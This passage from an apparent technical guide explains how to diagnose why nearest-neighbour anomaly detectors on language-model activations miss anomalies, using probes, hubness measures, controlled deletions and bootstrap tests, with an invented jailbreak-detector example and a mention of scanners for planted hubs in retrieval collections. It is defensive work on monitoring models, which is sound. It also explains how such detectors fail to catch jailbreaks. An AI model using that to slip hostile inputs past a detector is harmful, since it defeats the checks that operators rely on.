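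Errors can also have several causes at once. In *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, Frochte (2026) examined a similarity score for artistic style and found that 20 of 89 artists had works less similar to each other than to another artist's. CSLS corrected the part of the problem that came from local density, but no correction removed the overlap between artists of the same tradition.

### Whether the layer carries the signal

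Before testing for hubs or concentration, the builder should check whether the activations distinguish anomalies from normal inputs. A linear probe can check this. It is a simple classifier that uses labelled activations to find one direction that separates the two groups. If the probe separates new examples well and the detector doesn't, the detector is missing a signal present in the activations. If the probe fails too, removing hubs is unlikely to help.

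The hemisphere task from Johnston and colleagues shows both situations, though with quantum entropy instead of a probe. On Mistral, quantum entropy had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.846 for LOF, so LOF missed part of the signal. On Llama, which had not learned the faulty rule, quantum entropy had an AUROC of only 0.622.

With 4,096 coordinates, the probe can separate 500 training examples perfectly even if their labels are random, so it should be judged only on held-out examples. A probe retrained on shuffled labels should have a held-out AUROC near 0.5. The held-out anomalies should also differ from the training anomalies in topic and wording, or the probe may succeed by recognising a name or a phrase.

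A linear probe can't detect an anomaly that changes only the spread of the activations. Activations with a 5% larger spread in every coordinate have the same mean as normal ones, so the probe does no better than chance. A detector that measures distance from the centre catches many of them, and giving the probe that distance as an extra input solves the problem.

### Measuring the geometry

The builder then measures the relative variance of squared distances, the intrinsic dimension, and the k-occurrence of each reference point over real queries. These measurements should use the vectors the detector compares, after any averaging, division by length or Mahalanobis rescaling.

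The queries used to identify hubs should be different from those used to evaluate the detector. Otherwise, a reference point could count as a hub because it appears in the nearest-neighbor lists of many missed anomalies, which would make the test circular. Identifying hubs also requires enough queries, since a small number can produce a high k-skewness by chance.

For comparison, the builder can simulate Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the reference set. Each simulated point is

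$$\tilde x = \mu + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,(x_i - \mu) ,$$

where the $g_i$ are standard normal numbers, drawn afresh for each point. This avoids computing the covariance matrix. If the real activations have much stronger hubs than the simulated ones, their covariance doesn't explain the hubs, and the builder should look for duplicates, garbled inputs and clusters.

The simulation needs a large reference set. If the true variance were equal in all 4,096 directions, data simulated from 500 vectors would have a participation ratio of about 446 instead of 4,096.

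The simulation can also test whether a weak signal explains the misses. The builder adds the average difference between anomalies and normal inputs to simulated queries, then runs the detector on them with simulated points as the reference set. If the detector misses about as many of these queries as of the real anomalies, a small shift among many varying directions is enough to explain the misses.

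### The neighbours of missed anomalies

If hubs cause a detector to miss anomalies, they should appear more often among the neighbours of missed anomalies than among those of caught ones. But the same pattern can appear when hubs aren't the cause. In the Gaussian example, the most central 2% of reference points fill about 45% of a normal query's neighbour list, and about 87% of the list for a query half as far from the centre. A detector that flags only large distances would miss the more central query with or without hubs, because that query is close to all the reference points.

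A fair test therefore compares missed anomalies with normal queries that have similar scores. If the normal queries' neighbour lists contain just as many hubs, we can conclude from the hubs only that the missed anomalies are near the centre.

The neighbours of missed anomalies may also be the opposite of hubs. If extreme reference points hide subtle anomalies, as Liu and colleagues argue, these neighbours should be far from the centre and have low k-occurrences.

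### Changing one thing at a time

Comparing neighbours can only show an association, so the next step is to change the geometry and see whether recall changes. After each change, the builder resets the threshold on the same normal inputs.

The most direct intervention is to delete the top hubs, and the control is to delete the same number of randomly chosen reference points, repeated with several random samples. In the Gaussian example, deleting a random 2% of the points raises the distance to the tenth neighbour by only about 0.005 units, far less than deleting the most central 2% does. Even the larger rise hardly affects recall, so the builder should compare recall rather than distances. The builder should also recount the hubs after the deletion because, as Salvy and colleagues point out, the next most central points become hubs.

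Dividing distances by each reference point's local scale weakens hubs, but it also corrects for differences in density between clusters. Wilkinghoff and Tan show mathematically that a similar correction removes the main effect of uneven density on the score. To tell the two effects apart, the builder can run a control that uses one scale for each cluster, which corrects the differences between clusters but leaves the hubs within them. In the example of recipes and legal letters, this control would be enough to stop the false alarms.

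The result also depends on the number of neighbours used for the scale. *Mind the Gap* (Wilkinghoff, Wichern and colleagues, 2026) found that a larger neighbourhood can make detection worse when it extends into another cluster. If rescaling doesn't improve detection at one neighbourhood size, hubs may still be causing the errors.

Centring activations and dividing them by their length also changes more than the hubs. *Anomalous Sound Detection Using Separation Features and Paired-Mixture Representation Learning* (2026) reports that division by length raised a Mahalanobis detector's overall performance score from 51.1% to 57.1%. That detector doesn't use neighbours, so weaker hubs can't explain the improvement. A builder can run the same control by applying the division to both a nearest-neighbour detector and a Mahalanobis detector. If both improve equally, hubs are probably not the reason.

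Projection to fewer dimensions needs a control that uses the same number of random directions. In the Gaussian example, the 16.5-unit shift stands out by 3 standard deviations in the full 4,096 dimensions. After projection to 500 dimensions, it stands out by 8.6 if the projection keeps the shift's direction, but by only about 1.1 on average if the 500 directions are random. If well-chosen directions improve detection more than random ones do, the discarded directions were hiding the signal, and the number of dimensions was not in itself the problem.

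The table shows how to read the results. Several patterns can occur together.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The probe fails as well as the detector | The layer has no usable signal |
| Deleting hubs raises recall, but deleting random points doesn't | Hubs hide anomalies |
| One scale per cluster helps as much as one per point | Clusters differ in density |
| Leading components help, but random directions don't | Irrelevant directions hide the signal |
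| The k-skewness falls, but recall stays the same | The hubs are harmless |
| Distances concentrate, but recall is high | Concentration is harmless |
| Most false alarms come from one topic or source | Harmless shift |

### How many inputs the test needs

A low false positive rate makes small changes in recall hard to measure, because only a few normal inputs determine the threshold. With $m$ normal inputs and a target rate $\alpha$, the relative error of the false positive rate is about

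$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha m}} .$$

The benchmark from Feng and colleagues has 2,160 normal inputs, so a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate depends on about 22 of them, and the relative error in that rate is 21%. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.4%. In the earlier example of two bell curves with means two standard deviations apart, recall would be 30% at the lower rate and 42% at the higher one. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 9,900 normal inputs.

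Using the same inputs before and after an intervention removes part of this error. The builder can estimate what remains with a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw a random sample of the normal inputs, with replacement and of the original size, and another of the anomalies.
2. Set the threshold and compute recall on these samples, once with the original detector and once with the changed one.
3. Record the difference in recall.
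4. Repeat this a thousand times and find the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the range includes zero, the intervention may have had no effect. Anyone who tries many interventions should confirm the best one on anomalies set aside for that purpose.

When anomalies are scarce, artificial ones can help choose settings. Wilkinghoff and Tan create them by taking each coordinate from a different, randomly chosen reference vector. On their sound data, these artificial anomalies were much more useful for choosing a good detector than the variance of normal scores. But they only represent anomalies that break the usual relationships between coordinates. In the Gaussian example, where the coordinates are independent, they would look exactly like normal inputs.

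### Tools and approximate search

The Python package *scikit-hubness*, by Feldbauer and colleagues, computes the k-skewness and the Robin Hood score and can apply several corrections. It has the same interface as scikit-learn, so a nearest-neighbour program needs only small changes to use corrected distances. The package dates from 2019, so a builder should check that it works with current versions of scikit-learn.

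Exact neighbour search is practical for most tests. Comparing 2,160 queries with 40,000 reference points requires computing about 86 million distances, which should take less than a minute on one processor core.

For much larger datasets, *On Finding Hubs in High Dimensions with Sampling* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SamHub. It finds the exact neighbours of $s$ randomly sampled points and keeps the $s$ points that appear most often among those neighbours as candidate hubs. Then it compares all $n$ points in the dataset with only these candidates. This takes about $2sn$ distance calculations instead of $n^2$, or a fifth as many if the sample is 10% of the data.

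On 31,420 points, SamHub found nine of the ten biggest hubs in 2.3 seconds, while the exact search took 115 seconds. SamHub works best when hubness is strong, because a point that appears in many nearest-neighbour lists is likely to appear in the sampled ones. Dong and colleagues derive a rule for $k = 1$ that gives a sample size of about 370 for finding a hub that is the nearest neighbour of 5% of 10,000 points.

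Approximate nearest-neighbor search programs can give misleading counts. Dong and colleagues tested Faiss-IVFPQ, which stores compressed vectors, and it found none of the ten biggest hubs in two datasets and two of the ten in a third. Another program, Hnswlib, found between six and ten of the ten.

Hnswlib searches a network of links between neighbouring points. Munyampirwa and colleagues found that searches in such networks pass through hubs mostly in their first 5% to 10% of steps, then move on to the query's own neighbourhood. Deleting hubs from the network could therefore make the search worse, and scores would rise because it would miss the true neighbours. The builder should run the deletion test with exact search, or at least rebuild the network after deleting the hubs.

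Hubs may also have been planted deliberately. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) presents a scanner for document collections that a language model searches. One of its checks measures how far each item's popularity lies above the median, in units of the median deviation, so that a few huge hubs can't distort the scale. In tests with planted hubs, the scanner caught 90% of them while flagging 0.2% of items. Applying this check to a detector takes enough queries, because if more than half of the reference points have a k-occurrence of zero, the median deviation is also zero and can't serve as a unit.

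### An invented example

Suppose a kNN detector with $k = 10$ and 10,000 reference prompts catches 200 of 500 jailbreaks (40% recall) at a threshold set on 2,160 normal prompts. All the results here are invented.

A linear probe reaches a held-out AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.50 when the labels are shuffled, so the layer contains the signal. The relative variance of squared distances is 0.04, as expected for Gaussian data with a participation ratio of 50. Over 5,000 separate normal queries, the k-skewness is 6, compared with 0.4 for random neighbours and 3 in the Gaussian simulation, so hubness is present and is stronger than the covariance explains.

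The 100 biggest hubs fill 24% of the places in the neighbor lists of missed jailbreaks, but only 11% in the lists of caught ones. They also fill 23% in the lists of normal prompts with the same scores as the missed jailbreaks, so the difference between missed and caught jailbreaks does not show that hubs cause the misses.

| Change | Recall | Control | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the 100 biggest hubs | 42% | Delete 100 random points | 40% |
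| One scale per reference point | 43% | One scale per cluster | 43% |
| Keep the 50 leading components | 64% | Keep 50 random directions | 21% |

The bootstrap range for the effect of deleting the hubs is −2 to +6 percentage points, so the deletion may have had no effect. The range for using only the 50 leading components is +15 to +33. The hubs are real but cause few of the errors, and the detector misses jailbreaks because thousands of other directions hide the signal. The builder could add a score based on the 50 leading components and keep the original score for anomalies that lie outside them.

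If deleting the hubs had instead raised recall to 60%, while random deletion still left it at 40%, hubs would be the likely cause. The builder should then check those 100 prompts for duplicates and garbled text, which are easier to remove than a property of the geometry.
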